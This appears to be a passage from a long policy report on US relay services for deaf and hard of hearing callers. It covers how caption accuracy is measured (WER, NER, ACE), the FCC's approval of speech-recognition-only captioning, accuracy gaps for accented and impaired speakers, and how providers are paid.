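The fillers in this example are ordinary words because MITRE's scoring rules do not penalise a caption for leaving out "um" or "ah". Some other rules also have odd results. A telephone number counts as one word, so a wrong digit is one error, the same as writing "exam" when the speaker said "examination". Punctuation does not count, so if a doctor says "No more tablets" and the caption reads "No, more tablets", the error rate is zero.

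MITRE acknowledges that WER weights every error equally, but argues that averaging over a large set of test calls partly makes up for this. Averaging does help if every service makes the same mix of errors, but MITRE notes in the same report that human assistants and speech recognition make different kinds. If one service mostly drops fillers and another mostly drops short words such as "not", a larger test makes the comparison more precise but leaves it misleading.

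WER remains in use because it is cheap and predictable. Once testers agree on a transcript and the acceptable variations, free software can align the captions with the transcript and count the differences. A provider that disputes its score can see which words the testers marked wrong.

### Weighing errors by severity

Several other metrics are designed to penalise the first caption more than the second. VIME (visible, invisible, minor and essential errors) sorts mistakes by their likely effect on the reader. A visible error looks wrong, so the user can ask the other person to repeat the sentence. An invisible error changes the meaning, but the sentence still reads normally. An essential error is a wrong but plausible detail, such as an incorrect time, dose or address. A minor error does not change the meaning.

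Under VIME, the missing "not" is one invisible error and the missing fillers are four minor errors, but VIME does not specify how much each kind should count. If an invisible error counts as one full error and a minor error as a tenth of one, the caption without "not" scores 5 per cent and the caption without fillers scores 2 per cent, so the dangerous caption now has the worse score. If a minor error counts as a quarter of a full error, both captions score 5 per cent. The result therefore depends on the weights chosen, and also on the judges, who may put the same error in different categories.

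NER, a model for live subtitles that regulators in several countries use, specifies a weight for each type of error. Its formula is (N − E − R) ÷ N, where N is the number of words in the captions, E is the total penalty for editing errors and R is the total penalty for recognition errors. According to *Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025), a serious error introduces false but credible information and carries a penalty of 1 point. The penalty is 0.5 for an error that confuses the reader and 0.25 for a minor one. Cuts that lose no information carry no penalty.

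ACE (automatic caption evaluation) scores captions with software instead of human judges. A language model estimates how easily a reader could predict each word from its context, since a word that is hard to guess probably carries more information. The software then estimates how much the captioned word differs in meaning from the spoken one and combines the two estimates into a penalty. A later version, ACE2, uses a neural language model that takes in more context.

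| Metric | "Not" missing | Four fillers missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WER (lower is better) | 5% | 20% |
| VIME | One invisible error | Four minor errors |
| NER (higher is better) | 18 ÷ 19 = 94.7% | 16 ÷ 16 = 100% |
| ACE | Heavy penalty expected | Light penalties expected |

Canada's broadcasting regulator set a 95 per cent target for live captions, based on word-for-word accuracy. From 2012 it had broadcasters check the captions on 265 programmes against the audio, and only 19 per cent of the programmes reached the target. Broadcasters complained that the test penalised skilful editing that kept the text readable. Canada withdrew the rule in 2016 and began evaluating a version of NER.

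The usual NER pass mark of 98 per cent comes from user tests, and later studies in Canada and Poland support it. A 1,000-word caption file can lose 20 points and still pass, which allows 80 minor errors or 20 serious ones. At 150 words a minute, 20 serious errors would mean about three credible falsehoods per minute of speech. A regulator that adopted NER for telephone calls would need a separate limit on serious errors, much as the speed-of-answer rule needs a second limit on very long waits.

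NER scores for software are now close to those for people. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen tested Lexi, a commercial automatic captioning system, and found that it averaged 99.03 per cent in English. A podcast with several speakers scored 97.37 per cent and failed. About 65 per cent of Lexi's errors were in punctuation, which WER ignores. The average left out mistakes about who was speaking, and fell significantly when the researchers counted them.

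### Do the scores match what people think?

A severity metric is worth the extra effort only if it predicts people's experience better than WER. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, at Gallaudet University, tested this with captions from live television. In a pilot study, 22 deaf and hard of hearing people watched 20 short clips without sound and rated the captions from 1 to 7. In the main study, 54 deaf and hard of hearing people and 17 hearing people each watched 24 clips with the sound on. The researchers removed as much of the delay as they could from the live captions so that it would not affect the ratings.

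They then correlated each metric with viewers' ratings. A correlation of −1 would mean that ratings fall in exact proportion as the error score rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. "Pop-on" captions appear a few lines at a time, and "roll-up" captions scroll.

| Metric | Pilot | Main study, pop-on | Main study, roll-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WER | −0.26 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Weighted WER | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.52 |
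| ACE | Not tested | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| ACE2 | Not tested | −0.63 | −0.53 |

In the main study the severity metrics did somewhat better than WER, and ACE2 did best. ACE2's best result explains only about 40 per cent of the variation in ratings between clips (0.63 squared), compared with 13 per cent for WER. With 36 clips, the differences between the metrics are also uncertain. Weighted WER was at a particular disadvantage because a patent dispute had led to the loss of its original weights, and the researchers had to approximate them from an old survey.

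An earlier study that MITRE describes also found that ACE predicted deaf and hard of hearing people's ratings better than WER did. The Gallaudet comparison did not include NER or VIME, so it cannot be used to rank them against ACE2.

The ratings are an imperfect guide. Four clips in the pilot had professionally prepared captions that were about 99 per cent accurate, but viewers rated them only 5.28 out of 7 on average, and for two of the clips, half the viewers said they had noticed errors. Viewers in the main study also complained about speed, missing speaker names and captions that covered part of the picture. Some of this applies only to television. Someone on the telephone can ask for a sentence to be repeated, but may also have to act on it.

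The results are good evidence against using any of these scores in place of asking users, but weaker evidence against using WER to check software or assistants. A viewer who rates a fluent caption highly may not know that the word "not" is missing, so a score could differ from viewers' ratings because the viewers are wrong. To find out, researchers would have to test whether people understood the information correctly, for instance by asking callers to write down a dose or an appointment time.

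### The MITRE working group

MITRE convened its working group in February 2023, and the group met every two weeks. Of its 11 voting seats, five went to companies that provide captioned calls or the technology for them (ClearCaptions, Hamilton Relay, InnoCaption, Sorenson and Ultratec). Three went to advocacy groups (the National Association of the Deaf, the Hearing Loss Association of America and TDI), two to researchers from Gallaudet and the Rochester Institute of Technology, and one to the Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning, an association of professional captioners.

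The group designed a test based on recorded conversations. Volunteers would talk without a script, and the recordings would match the mix of real calls, so if three-quarters of calls were residential, three-quarters of the recordings would be too. Emergency calls would get extra weight because of their importance. The speakers would include children under eight, elderly people and people with deaf accents, and some recordings would have background noise or a poor connection.

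An independent organisation would play these recordings to each service through the telephone network. It would keep them secret while they were in use, so that nobody could train an assistant or tune software on them, and release them afterwards. It would publish average scores with confidence intervals, and providers could challenge a result before a separate body. The privacy rules also complicate this testing, because they limit how far anyone can study real calls to learn what a typical one sounds like.

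To measure delay, testers would choose at least 20 words from each call before looking at the captions, then record the time between hearing each word and seeing it in full. They would time the first version of the word to appear, even if it was wrong, and track corrections separately. This method answers one of the FCC's questions from 2020, but providers could still improve their results by guessing hastily unless corrections also count.

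Recordings make the test repeatable, but they leave out the interaction of a real call, where a user who reads a garbled address can ask for it again, and a delay of several seconds may make both people start talking at once. The Disability Advisory Committee had wanted tests to reflect this back-and-forth. The working group's method would measure how well a service transcribes one side of a conversation, but not whether the two people could manage the conversation.

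The group proposed using WER until someone finds a better accuracy metric. It said a replacement must match people's perceptions more closely than WER, give identical captions the same score every time, and not change a service's score merely because the topic changes. It must also be affordable to use on hundreds of samples. Ideally, scores would be comparable from year to year and make sense to a lay reader. The group worried that a metric on which every service scores between 97 and 99 per cent would overstate quality.

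Severity metrics tend to have different strengths and weaknesses depending on whether people or software score the errors. Human judges can recognise a dangerous error, but they are expensive and may disagree. Software gives a repeatable score, but it may not be possible to explain why a caption lost points.

The recommendations had these levels of support:

| Recommendation | Support |
| --- | --- |
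| Start developing formal standards through a body accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) | Unanimous |
| Keep refining the metrics, since no single measure suits every user | Unanimous |
| Separate what is feasible today from what functional equivalence requires | Unanimous |
| Adopt the test method | Unanimous |
| Measure WER and delay, and survey how services handle punctuation and non-speech sounds | Ten of the 11 seats |
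| Publish research plans and results | No consensus on how |
| Do more research and set thresholds that apply equally to software and human assistants | Unanimous |

Four of the companies wanted the FCC to seek public comment on every research design it funded before approving it. The other seven members preferred a looser commitment to release test methods and results in good time.

Support for WER was also more qualified than it appears in the table. The captioners' alliance added a statement opposing WER as the sole measure of accuracy, and seven other group members signed it, including representatives of all three consumer organisations. Several signatories had supported measuring WER, so they evidently accepted it as one piece of evidence. A larger weakness, which the group conceded, was that it had not surveyed a large sample of people who use captioned calls.

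### What is feasible and what equivalence requires

The members' most important unanimous recommendation is based on their admission that "the caption quality required to provide functional equivalence may not be achievable today", which they said was true by any measure. They advised the FCC to distinguish feasible service from equivalent service when setting metrics, and to keep reassessing the metrics so that the gap between the two narrows.

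The companies that sell captioned calls had little to gain from saying this, which makes the agreement more persuasive. It also conflicts with the FCC's position in the Sorenson case that a service meeting the minimum standards is functionally equivalent by definition. If the FCC filled in the blanks in its 2020 draft with the average provider's current error rate, then by the FCC's reasoning, captions at that rate would become functionally equivalent the day the rule took effect, even though the providers doubted that they were.

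The FCC could instead publish two figures. Suppose testing shows that good services average a WER of 8 per cent, and user research shows that callers follow a conversation as well as hearing people do only when the rate is below 3 per cent. The FCC could require 8 per cent as a condition of payment and publish 3 per cent as the goal. Providers could stay in business, and the public could see that the required rate was five percentage points short of the goal. The statute allows this, since it calls for equivalent service "to the extent possible".

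The lower standard is still risky. In its statement on WER, the captioners' alliance warned the FCC against making the lowest achievable accuracy the minimum requirement, because many people with greater hearing loss need better captions than that. A minimum based on current performance may also remain unchanged long after the technology improves, as the typing speed requirement of 60 words a minute did. The group advised the FCC to reassess the metrics continually, but this would help only if the FCC acted more promptly than it has in revising its other standards.

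The second figure does not exist yet. The group asked for research comparing captioned calls with ordinary voice calls, and for studies of how accuracy and delay combine, since a user might accept slower captions for a call about medication but not for a chat with a grandchild. Until researchers do this work, the FCC can set a feasible minimum but can only guess how far that minimum falls short of functional equivalence.

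### Testing automated IP Relay

In January 2026 the FCC asked how to apply these ideas to fully automated IP Relay. These services use the same speech recognition engines as the providers' captioned calls, so the same metrics could apply. But the FCC believes that most people who use captions also rely on what hearing they have, while most IP Relay users have only the text. It therefore asked whether IP Relay should have a stricter accuracy standard, and whether IP Relay users need a different limit on delay because they type their replies.

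There is a strong case for a stricter standard, because a person with no usable hearing cannot catch a missing "not", as someone who hears part of the reply might. However, if the FCC set thresholds according to user satisfaction, it could easily end up with a looser standard instead. A BBC study that Arroyo Chavez and colleagues describe found that viewers who use their hearing are much less tolerant of errors and delay than those who don't. In the Gallaudet study, too, hearing viewers complained more about errors in live captions than deaf and hard of hearing viewers did. The threshold for IP Relay should depend on whether users receive the right information, because the people who most need accurate text are the least able to notice errors in it.

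For the synthetic voice, the current rule requires only that assistants speak clearly and articulately. The FCC asked whether panels of listeners could test the voice by how many words they recognise, or whether existing industry measures of audio quality would be enough. It had set this question aside in 2000, when it declined to measure how well human assistants speak. Recorded tests would avoid one of its objections from that time, because a tester can send every service through the same telephone connection.

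For video relay, the FCC used the notice to ask about captions instead of a metric. Providers would caption what the interpreter says aloud, so that signers could check it against what they signed. This would give signers some of the control that voice callers have from hearing their own words. But the check would depend on accurate captions, and even a faithful interpretation may look wrong because American Sign Language and English have different grammar.

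The FCC asked whether an independent organisation should do most of the testing or whether providers should also submit their own results, and whether self-reported scores should have a different pass mark. A provider that uses both software and human assistants might have to report results for each separately. The FCC also asked whether to publish a dashboard of results, and whether a provider that falls short should have to file an improvement plan or receive less money until it meets the standard.

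Reduced payment would give providers a direct reason to improve, but small differences in test scores would also cost them money. Suppose the maximum WER is 10 per cent and a provider averages 11 per cent over 100 test calls, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between calls. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 11 ± 1.6, or 9.4 to 12.6 per cent, so the provider's true average may be within the limit. With 400 calls and the same average, the interval narrows to between 10.2 and 11.8 per cent, and the provider is clearly over the limit. The working group advised against basing decisions on statistically insignificant differences. A payment rule that followed this advice would need many test calls for each provider.

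The FCC accepted comments on the notice until April 16, 2026, and replies until May 18, according to its *CGB Announces Comment Dates for Internet-Based TRS Modernization NPRM* (2026). Many of the notice's questions repeat those in the 2020 proposal on captions, which consumer groups and researchers answered in March 2021. According to TDI's *Consumer Groups and Accessibility Researchers Respond to FCC's Proposed Rulemaking* (2021), they wanted an ANSI-accredited body to develop the metrics and an independent organisation to run the tests. They credited the providers with developing their own test method but objected that nobody else had taken part. They also asked the FCC to post the results on its website and to apply the same tests to software and human assistants.

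## Replacing human assistants with speech recognition

Captioned calling used speech recognition before the FCC allowed it to be done without a human assistant. A communications assistant (CA) listened to the other party and repeated the words into a program trained on the CA's own voice. The program turned this speech into captions, which the CA had a brief chance to correct. In June 2018 the FCC ruled that providers could leave out the CA and send the other party's voice directly to the software.

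### The 2018 ruling

The FCC made the change through a declaratory ruling, which interprets existing law. As summarised in the Federal Register (2018), the FCC reasoned that Section 225 describes relay as telephone services that "provide the ability" to communicate in a functionally equivalent manner, without specifying whether a person or a machine does the converting. The FCC's own definition of internet captioned calls (IP CTS) doesn't specify this either. The agency was already paying for captions that software produced with an assistant's help, and it didn't think removing the assistant would fundamentally change the service. Congress had also told it to encourage new technology and provide relay efficiently, and software would remove most of the staff costs.

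Those costs were rising quickly as use of IP CTS grew from about 29 million minutes in 2011 to 362 million in 2017. The FCC also expected software to produce captions faster, to give callers more privacy because no assistant would be listening, and to keep working when severe weather closed a call centre.

This reading of the statute is persuasive because nothing in the definition requires a person to do the work. The comparison with assisted captions is weaker. An assistant who clearly repeats a mumbled sentence has done the hardest part of the job before the software starts. Without the assistant, the software has to handle the mumbling, the accent and the bad line by itself. Whether it does so well enough to be functionally equivalent is a question of fact, and the FCC had no accuracy standard for answering it.

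The ruling allowed providers to caption calls with software alone, but they could also keep their assistants or use stenographers. A company that wanted to use software had to apply to the FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau, provide evidence that its system met the mandatory minimum standards, and explain how it would keep calls confidential. If it planned to combine software with assistants, it had to say when it would switch between them.

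### The tests and their critics

The FCC relied on tests by MITRE as evidence that the software was good enough. The Clear2Connect Coalition argued in 2019 that these tests did not resemble real calls. It said the early phases covered a narrow range of subjects under carefully chosen conditions, with a small and unrepresentative sample of users. MITRE did not test calls in real time, calls with poor sound, or speakers other than adult men, and it counted only misspelled and missing words as errors.

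Most of these criticisms come from a letter that CaptionCall, a captioning company that employed assistants, sent to the FCC in December 2017. CaptionCall had a commercial reason to slow the change. The FCC Disability Advisory Committee lists three phases of MITRE's work, and the criticisms concern the early ones. But if the account is accurate, the gaps are serious, because many people use captions to talk to their grandchildren, and a test with only adult male voices cannot measure how well software transcribes a child's speech. MITRE's March 2016 report on its second phase had recommended more usability testing to determine whether software could match the existing service.

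In a later press release, the Clear2Connect Coalition added that the comparison was invalid because MITRE had tested different technologies by different methods, and that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

At the June 2018 meeting, FCC commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel said that "the approach here is backwards" because the agency was introducing speech recognition before it had dealt with quality (Hearing Review, *FCC Proposes Automating Phone Captioning*, 2018). Sprint, a relay provider, asked the FCC to reconsider, and TDI and ten other consumer and research groups supported the request. They wanted the FCC to keep software-only captions out of the programme until such captions matched the quality, privacy and reliability of existing services.

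The FCC answered that software-only services would generate the data it needed to improve the rules. After the first certifications, its chairman maintained in a letter to Senator Jerry Moran that software-only providers could meet the agency's core service obligations and improve speed, accuracy, reliability and privacy.

Learning from live service is reasonable if someone measures the results and dissatisfied users can leave. The FCC expected users to choose providers by overall quality, but the Clear2Connect Coalition doubted that they would. Many captions users are elderly and may not know that only some services employ assistants. The coalition cited a 2017 report for the British charity network Citizens Advice, in which Merola and Greenhalgh found that people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as younger customers to have kept the same broadband contract for over ten years.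 It also pointed to television captions. The FCC had expected competition to keep their quality up, but in 2014 it conceded that this had not happened and adopted quality rules.

The television precedent is the coalition's best argument because it concerns the same regulator, the same kind of product and many of the same users. Rosenworcel's objection also proved sound, but she acted on it less firmly than she had stated it. By 2024 she chaired the FCC, and the agency was still certifying software-only services without a numerical accuracy standard.

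### Rules for assistants, applied to software

The FCC applied its existing standards for human assistants to speech recognition software rather than writing new ones, as its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) on ClearCaptions shows. ClearCaptions already ran a captioning service with human assistants and wanted to add software from an outside supplier.

| Existing rule | What ClearCaptions offered |
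| --- | --- |
| Answer 85% of calls within 10 seconds | Connection to the software in under two seconds, with no queue |
| Type at least 60 words a minute | Transcripts of recordings used in stenographers' tests |
| Competent spelling and grammar, and verbatim relay | Accuracy tests against human-assisted services |
| Keep no record of a conversation after the call | Contracts that forbid suppliers to store audio or captions |
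| Have backup equipment | A supplier aiming to be available 99.99% of the time |
| Give emergency calls priority | An assistant if one is free, otherwise the software |

Some of these rules suit software well. A computer can take many calls at once, so waiting for an answer is almost no longer a problem. Availability of 99.99 per cent allows about four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, although the supplier promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to achieve it.

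Other rules constrain software much less than they constrained human assistants. Sixty words a minute was a demanding speed for a typist but is trivial for a speech recogniser. The ban on intentionally altering a conversation restrains an assistant who might soften an insult, but not software that turns "can" into "can't", because the software has no intention. The FCC also said in 2007 that captions must keep up with the other party's speech. It said that a provider whose captions lag too far behind is no longer offering relay and cannot charge for the call, but it never specified a maximum delay.

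Confidentiality changed the most, because the rule once governed a person who heard the call and now governs companies that process the audio. The Clear2Connect Coalition had warned that suppliers improve speech software by training it, which may involve people listening to recordings. It cited an April 2019 Bloomberg report that Amazon employees were listening to what customers said to its voice assistant, Alexa. The FCC replied that the ban on keeping call content applies to anyone a provider uses, and it accepted ClearCaptions' assurance that its contracts would bind its suppliers.

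This resolves the legal objection, but checking that a supplier follows a contract is harder than inspecting a room full of assistants. The FCC reserved the right to visit ClearCaptions without notice, but the audio would go to another company's computers. The ban also reduces accuracy, because a supplier that obeys it cannot study the real relay calls its software got wrong.

ClearCaptions planned to start by using software only for overflow calls, when every assistant was busy. This makes the speed-of-answer rule much easier to meet. If assistants answer 700 of 1,000 calls within 10 seconds and the software answers the other 300 within two seconds, the company scores 100 per cent, although it might have failed without the software. The FCC required separate figures for each kind of call but still judged compliance on the total.

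### Certifications and test results

MachineGenius was the first company to win approval, in 2020. Next TV's *FCC (Conditionally) OKs First Automatic IP Captioning* noted that the technology could replace the human assistants on captioned calls. Clarity Products followed in June with an app called CaptionMate (Hearing Loss Association of America, *FCC Grants Conditional Certification to Clarity Products to Provide IP CTS*, 2020). InnoCaption, certified in December, let users choose between software and an assistant (FCC, 2020). CaptionCall, the source of the complaints about MITRE's tests, won approval in August 2021. Like ClearCaptions, it planned to use software when no assistant was available (FCC, *CaptionCall Certified to Provide IP CTS Using Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2021).

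The FCC's National Test Lab, which MITRE runs, tested the applicants' software. The CaptionCall figures are from extracts of its certification order that Noble (2021), an accessibility specialist at the education company Pearson, posted to a web-standards mailing list. The other figures are from the ClearCaptions order. Each range runs from the easiest call scenario to the hardest.

| Service | Certified | Word error rate |
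| --- | --- | --- |
| MachineGenius | 2020 | 2.7–8.2% |
| Clarity Products | June 2020 | 6.3–35.9% |
| InnoCaption | December 2020 | 4.2–12.0% |
| ClearCaptions | April 2021 | 3.5–14.8% |
| CaptionCall | August 2021 | 2.9–14.5% |
| Human-assisted services, on average | Already operating | 8.9–19.5% |

Software was also faster. ClearCaptions' median delay ranged from 2.8 to 6.1 seconds and CaptionCall's from 3.3 to 3.8, while human-assisted services averaged between 5.2 and 17.8. A delay of 17.8 seconds would make ordinary conversation nearly impossible.

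Four of the five companies compare well with the human-assisted services on accuracy. At Clarity's highest error rate, more than one word in three was wrong, missing or added, nearly twice the human average in its hardest scenario. The FCC still certified Clarity, and its rules set no maximum error rate above which it had to refuse.

ClearCaptions submitted two further sets of results. It ran 600 test calls of its own from ten scripts. For each script, software captioned 30 calls and assistants captioned 30. The scripts covered personal calls, business calls and recorded menus, with four accents and with clear sound, static or background noise. Software had the better average on nine scripts. ClearCaptions estimated a 73.65 per cent chance that software would caption a given call more accurately than an assistant, so an assistant would have captioned about one call in four at least as accurately.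 The company designed the scripts to reflect just over 80 per cent of its real calls. If the remaining calls were the unusual ones, they may well have been the hardest to caption.

ClearCaptions also paid Cositics, a consulting firm that studies captioning services, to test the software. Cositics counted "vital details", words whose loss or replacement changes a sentence's meaning.

| Average result | ClearCaptions software | Human-assisted services |
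| --- | --- | --- |
| Vital details missing | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| Vital details changed | 2.69 | 3.56 |
| All words missing | 0.51 | 2.82 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.3% | 97.5% |

The software did better than the human-assisted services on every measure. It lost about 80 per cent fewer vital details, but changed only about a quarter fewer. Changed details made up nearly nine-tenths of its vital errors, compared with about two-thirds for the human-assisted services. Changed details can be invisible errors, which give the reader no warning. Consumer groups had asked the FCC not to rely on word error rate alone. The FCC treated the Cositics results as a sufficient answer, without commenting on the kind of error that remained.

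In all these tests, the FCC compared software with human-assisted captions, whereas the standard in Section 225 is an ordinary voice call. The Disability Advisory Committee had suggested the lower benchmark in October 2018, when it advised the FCC to base minimum standards on the current performance of human-assisted services. That benchmark is the sensible one for deciding whether a replacement makes users worse off, but meeting it does little to show equivalence. If human-assisted services get one word in five wrong on a difficult call, software that gets one in seven wrong is an improvement, but the call may still be very hard to follow.

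Certification was conditional and lasted up to two years. In response to the objection that laboratory calls were unrealistic, the FCC promised to verify each service under real operating conditions during that period. ClearCaptions had to report complaints every quarter, identify the calls that software handled, and tell the FCC if it changed suppliers. The FCC could also ask for more test results. But it collected little evidence that could settle whether the objection was right. None of the routine reports measured accuracy on real calls, and complaints would miss the most dangerous errors, which are the ones users do not notice.

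The consumer groups had softened their opposition by March 2021. They still wanted standards first, but told the FCC that they would not specifically oppose pending applications if the software matched the quality of services already certified. In 2024 the FCC also approved NexTalk, Rogervoice, Nagish and Global Caption. TDI's *NexTalk* describes the consumer groups' complaint that the company had claimed "90% accuracy out of the box" and 85 to 95 per cent for business calls without explaining how it measured accuracy.

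In January 2026, the FCC took a favourable view of software, based partly on aggregate results from its lab tests. These results are good evidence that the average call has not suffered, but they can hide large differences between callers.

### Whose speech the software gets wrong

On a captioned call, the software transcribes the other party, so a user with a standard American accent will get poor captions if the software cannot follow a brother whose speech is slurred after a stroke, a pharmacist who learned English as an adult, or a deaf friend. Users whose families and neighbours speak a dialect will have this trouble on many of their calls.

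The cause is partly the training data. Feng, Halpern and colleagues, whose research consumer groups cited to the FCC in 2024, found that developers typically train speech recognition on native speakers of a "standard" variety of a language. The software therefore learns from fewer examples of regional and foreign accents. TDI, NAD and HLAA's *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024) extends the point to ethnic and racial minorities and to people with various medical conditions. The three groups add that these speakers are more likely to live and work in noisy places, which lowers accuracy further.

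A July 2018 Washington Post investigation, cited by the Clear2Connect Coalition, found that Google's and Amazon's voice assistants were 30 per cent less likely to understand people with non-American accents than native-born users. That figure concerns short commands to household devices. The studies of African American English that TDI, NAD and HLAA cite date from 2019 to 2023. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so this evidence is a better guide to which speakers the FCC should include in its tests than to the size of the gap today.

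Five years after the ruling, Bochner, Indelicato and Konnur (2023) wrote in *Effects of Sound Quality on the Accuracy of Telephone Captions* that little was still known about how degraded telephone sound affects the intelligibility of automatic captions.

The companies accept that software struggles with some calls. ClearCaptions told the FCC in 2024 that software alone was "not ready for the complexity of all IP CTS calls", and that calls with dialects, accents, noise or non-standard speech should go to a human assistant. It also reported that 89 per cent of the software-captioned calls it evaluated in June 2021 reached 95 per cent accuracy. Nagish reported average accuracy of 95 per cent in laboratory tests. At 150 words a minute, 95 per cent accuracy means seven or eight errors a minute.

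Software can have a lower average error rate than a human-assisted service and still caption a minority of people much less accurately. Suppose software captions nine-tenths of the people on the other end of the line with a 4 per cent error rate and the remaining tenth with a 25 per cent error rate. Its average error rate is (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 25), or 6.1 per cent. A human-assisted service with a 9 per cent error rate for everyone would have a worse average, although it would caption that tenth far more accurately.

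Human assistants also find some speakers hard to understand, so to compare them with speech recognition, the FCC would need to test both on the same voices and publish the results for each group of speakers. The error rates it cited when certifying ClearCaptions and CaptionCall are for call scenarios, so they do not show how well either service captioned older, accented or speech-disabled speakers.

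### The 2024 petition for a human option

In May 2024 three advocacy groups, the Hearing Loss Association of America (HLAA), TDI and the National Association of the Deaf (NAD), asked the FCC to give captions users a right to human help. According to Rolka Loube's *FCC Seeks Comment on a Petition to Require a Communications Assistant Option* (2024), they asked the FCC to require providers that use speech recognition to let users switch to an assistant at any point in a call, to stop certifying software-only services until it had decided on that rule, and to finish its work on quality standards that apply equally to people and software. The TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, drafted the petition and criticised the FCC for failing for nearly a decade to develop such standards (TLPC, 2024).

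The FCC invited comments in August 2024, and TDI, NAD and HLAA describe the responses in their reply. CaptionCall, Hamilton Relay and the makers of CapTel phones supported letting users switch between software and assistants. ClearCaptions and Nagish objected. According to the reply, all of these companies except ClearCaptions supported common performance standards.

The split partly reflects the companies' business models. CaptionCall, which already employed assistants, said it was willing to explore selling their services to rivals that had none. Nagish, a software-only company, would have to hire and train assistants or buy the service from another provider, and it objected to the high fixed costs. These financial interests don't discredit either position, but they make the companies' preferences weak evidence of what users need.

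Nagish also argued that people who want an assistant can choose a provider that offers one. TDI, NAD and HLAA replied that users cannot change providers mid-call, which is when captions fail. Incarcerated people cannot choose a provider at all. In July 2024 the FCC allowed prisons and jails to register captioning devices for shared use, and the institution picks the company. Competition cannot protect these users, so the case for requiring a human option is strongest for them.

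ClearCaptions objected that users, especially older ones, might find the choice confusing and choose badly. Its own system decides automatically when to move a call to an assistant. TDI, NAD and HLAA called it offensive to suggest that users could not judge for themselves, and argued that the person reading a transcript is best placed to know when it is incomprehensible. InnoCaption has offered users a choice since 2020, so the idea is at least workable.

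Each side is right about a different kind of error. A user can see that a caption is gibberish and ask for help, but has no reason to switch to a human assistant when a fluent caption has lost the word "not". An automatic system might catch some of those errors if the software assigns low confidence to a word, but it will miss errors to which the software assigns high confidence. A service could use both methods, letting the company's system move doubtful calls to a human assistant and letting the user overrule it.

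Switching would also make some calls worse. On ClearCaptions' 2020 figures, a user who switched to an assistant at random would usually get later and less accurate captions. The option is useful only if people choose it mainly for calls that software handles badly, which seems likely when the captions are visibly broken. The wait for an assistant would also need a limit, because a right to an assistant is of little use to someone who has to wait two minutes for one while a doctor reads out test results.

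TDI, NAD and HLAA expected the rule to improve the software too. Assistants cost more than software, so providers would want to give users fewer reasons to request them. Those requests would also show where the software fails, and providers could count them without keeping any of the conversation, which avoids the privacy problem that blocks other checks on real calls. But a provider could also reduce requests by hiding the button or making the switch slow, so the FCC would have to test captions independently to know whether fewer requests meant better captions.

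The FCC had already taken a milder step in July 2024, when it adopted separate payment rates for human-assisted and software-only captions. It had considered the idea in 2020 and proposed it in 2022, according to the FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024). The FCC said that human-assisted captions might be essential to functional equivalence on "a substantial portion of IP CTS calls". The higher rate for assisted captions gives companies a reason to keep assistants, but doesn't entitle any individual user to reach one.

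### Fully automated IP Relay

While the petition was pending, the FCC extended automation to calls in which the user types. In late 2024 it conditionally certified InnoCaption and Nagish to run IP Relay without human assistants. The calls go straight from an app to the person being called, so they need no call centre. InnoCaption lets the user pick the voice and says it speaks the typed message verbatim. Nagish says it chose voices that people unused to synthesised speech can understand, and that its software pauses longer for a full stop than for a comma.

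Automation changes IP Relay more than captioned calls, because an IP Relay user may depend on software for both sides of the conversation. Someone who answers the phone and hears a synthetic voice may take it for a sales call and hang up, with no assistant on the line to explain. But some people will prefer to discuss a diagnosis or a debt without a stranger listening, even though a fully automated call is not private from the companies that process it. The coalition of accessibility organisations that questioned how the service would perform in real calls also welcomed the wider choice.

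By January 2026, T-Mobile was the only company offering IP Relay with human assistants, so a single business decision could end the human service. The Fund also paid the same rate per minute whether or not a human assistant handled the call, which made the human service less profitable because assistants had to be paid.

The FCC therefore asked whether it should act to prevent human-assisted IP Relay from disappearing. It could require every IP Relay service to include a human option, or rely on users' freedom to choose between automated and assisted services. The FCC cited the 2024 petition as a parallel request but did not rule on it.

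Relying on users to choose a human-assisted provider is riskier for IP Relay than for captioned calls, because T-Mobile is the only such IP Relay provider left and users would lose the choice if it left. Requiring every company to have assistants would protect users in the middle of a call, but a small software company might have to pay people to wait for a handful of requests. Providers could spread that cost by sharing a pool of assistants, which the Fund could pay for by the minute. CaptionCall's offer to explore selling assisted captions to its rivals suggests that this could work for speech-to-text. For IP Relay, the assistants would also have to read the user's typing aloud, and the provider would have to transfer the call without dropping either party.

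## How providers are paid

Whether a provider keeps human assistants depends largely on what the TRS Fund pays for their time. The Fund pays by the conversation minute, so a provider can increase its profit by handling more calls or by lowering its cost per minute. Better service raises its income only if it attracts or keeps users. The Fund pays nothing for the time an assistant spends waiting for a call, although the provider still pays the assistant's wages.

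Section 225 lets the Fund cover costs "caused by" relay. In 2004 the FCC interpreted this to mean the reasonable costs of meeting the mandatory minimum standards. It has used several formulas to set rates from those costs, and each has given providers different incentives to spend, save or grow.

### Projected costs and a return on capital

Until 2007, the FCC set the video relay rate each year from the average of the providers' cost forecasts. The rate covered wages, overheads and executive pay, plus an 11.25 per cent return on capital investment, but no mark-up on other expenses. For 2005-06, the National Exchange Carrier Association, then the Fund's administrator, proposed $5.924 a minute for video relay and $1.312 for IP Relay. It had disallowed costs in only two instances, according to the Federal Register (2005).

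This formula rewarded high forecasts, since a company that overestimated its costs raised the average, which raised the rate. In 2010 the FCC concluded that the forecasts consistently overstated costs. Setting the rate every year also weakened the incentive to save, because a company that cut its costs one year helped to lower its rate the next.

The 11.25 per cent rate of return came from the regulation of monopoly telephone companies, which own expensive networks, whereas a relay company spends mainly on staff. Sorenson calculated that the return would amount to less than 2 per cent of its total costs, which implies capital worth less than about 18 per cent of a year's costs. In principle, the formula made buying equipment more profitable than hiring interpreters, but the inflated forecasts mattered more because they gave companies a profit on every minute.

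### The average of state rates

In 2007 the FCC adopted the Multistate Average Rate Structure (MARS) for analog relay, and it used the same method for internet captions (IP CTS) until 2018. The MARS rate is the total that state relay programmes paid for a service within their borders, divided by the number of minutes. A captioning company could no longer raise its rate by inflating a forecast, and it could keep whatever it saved.

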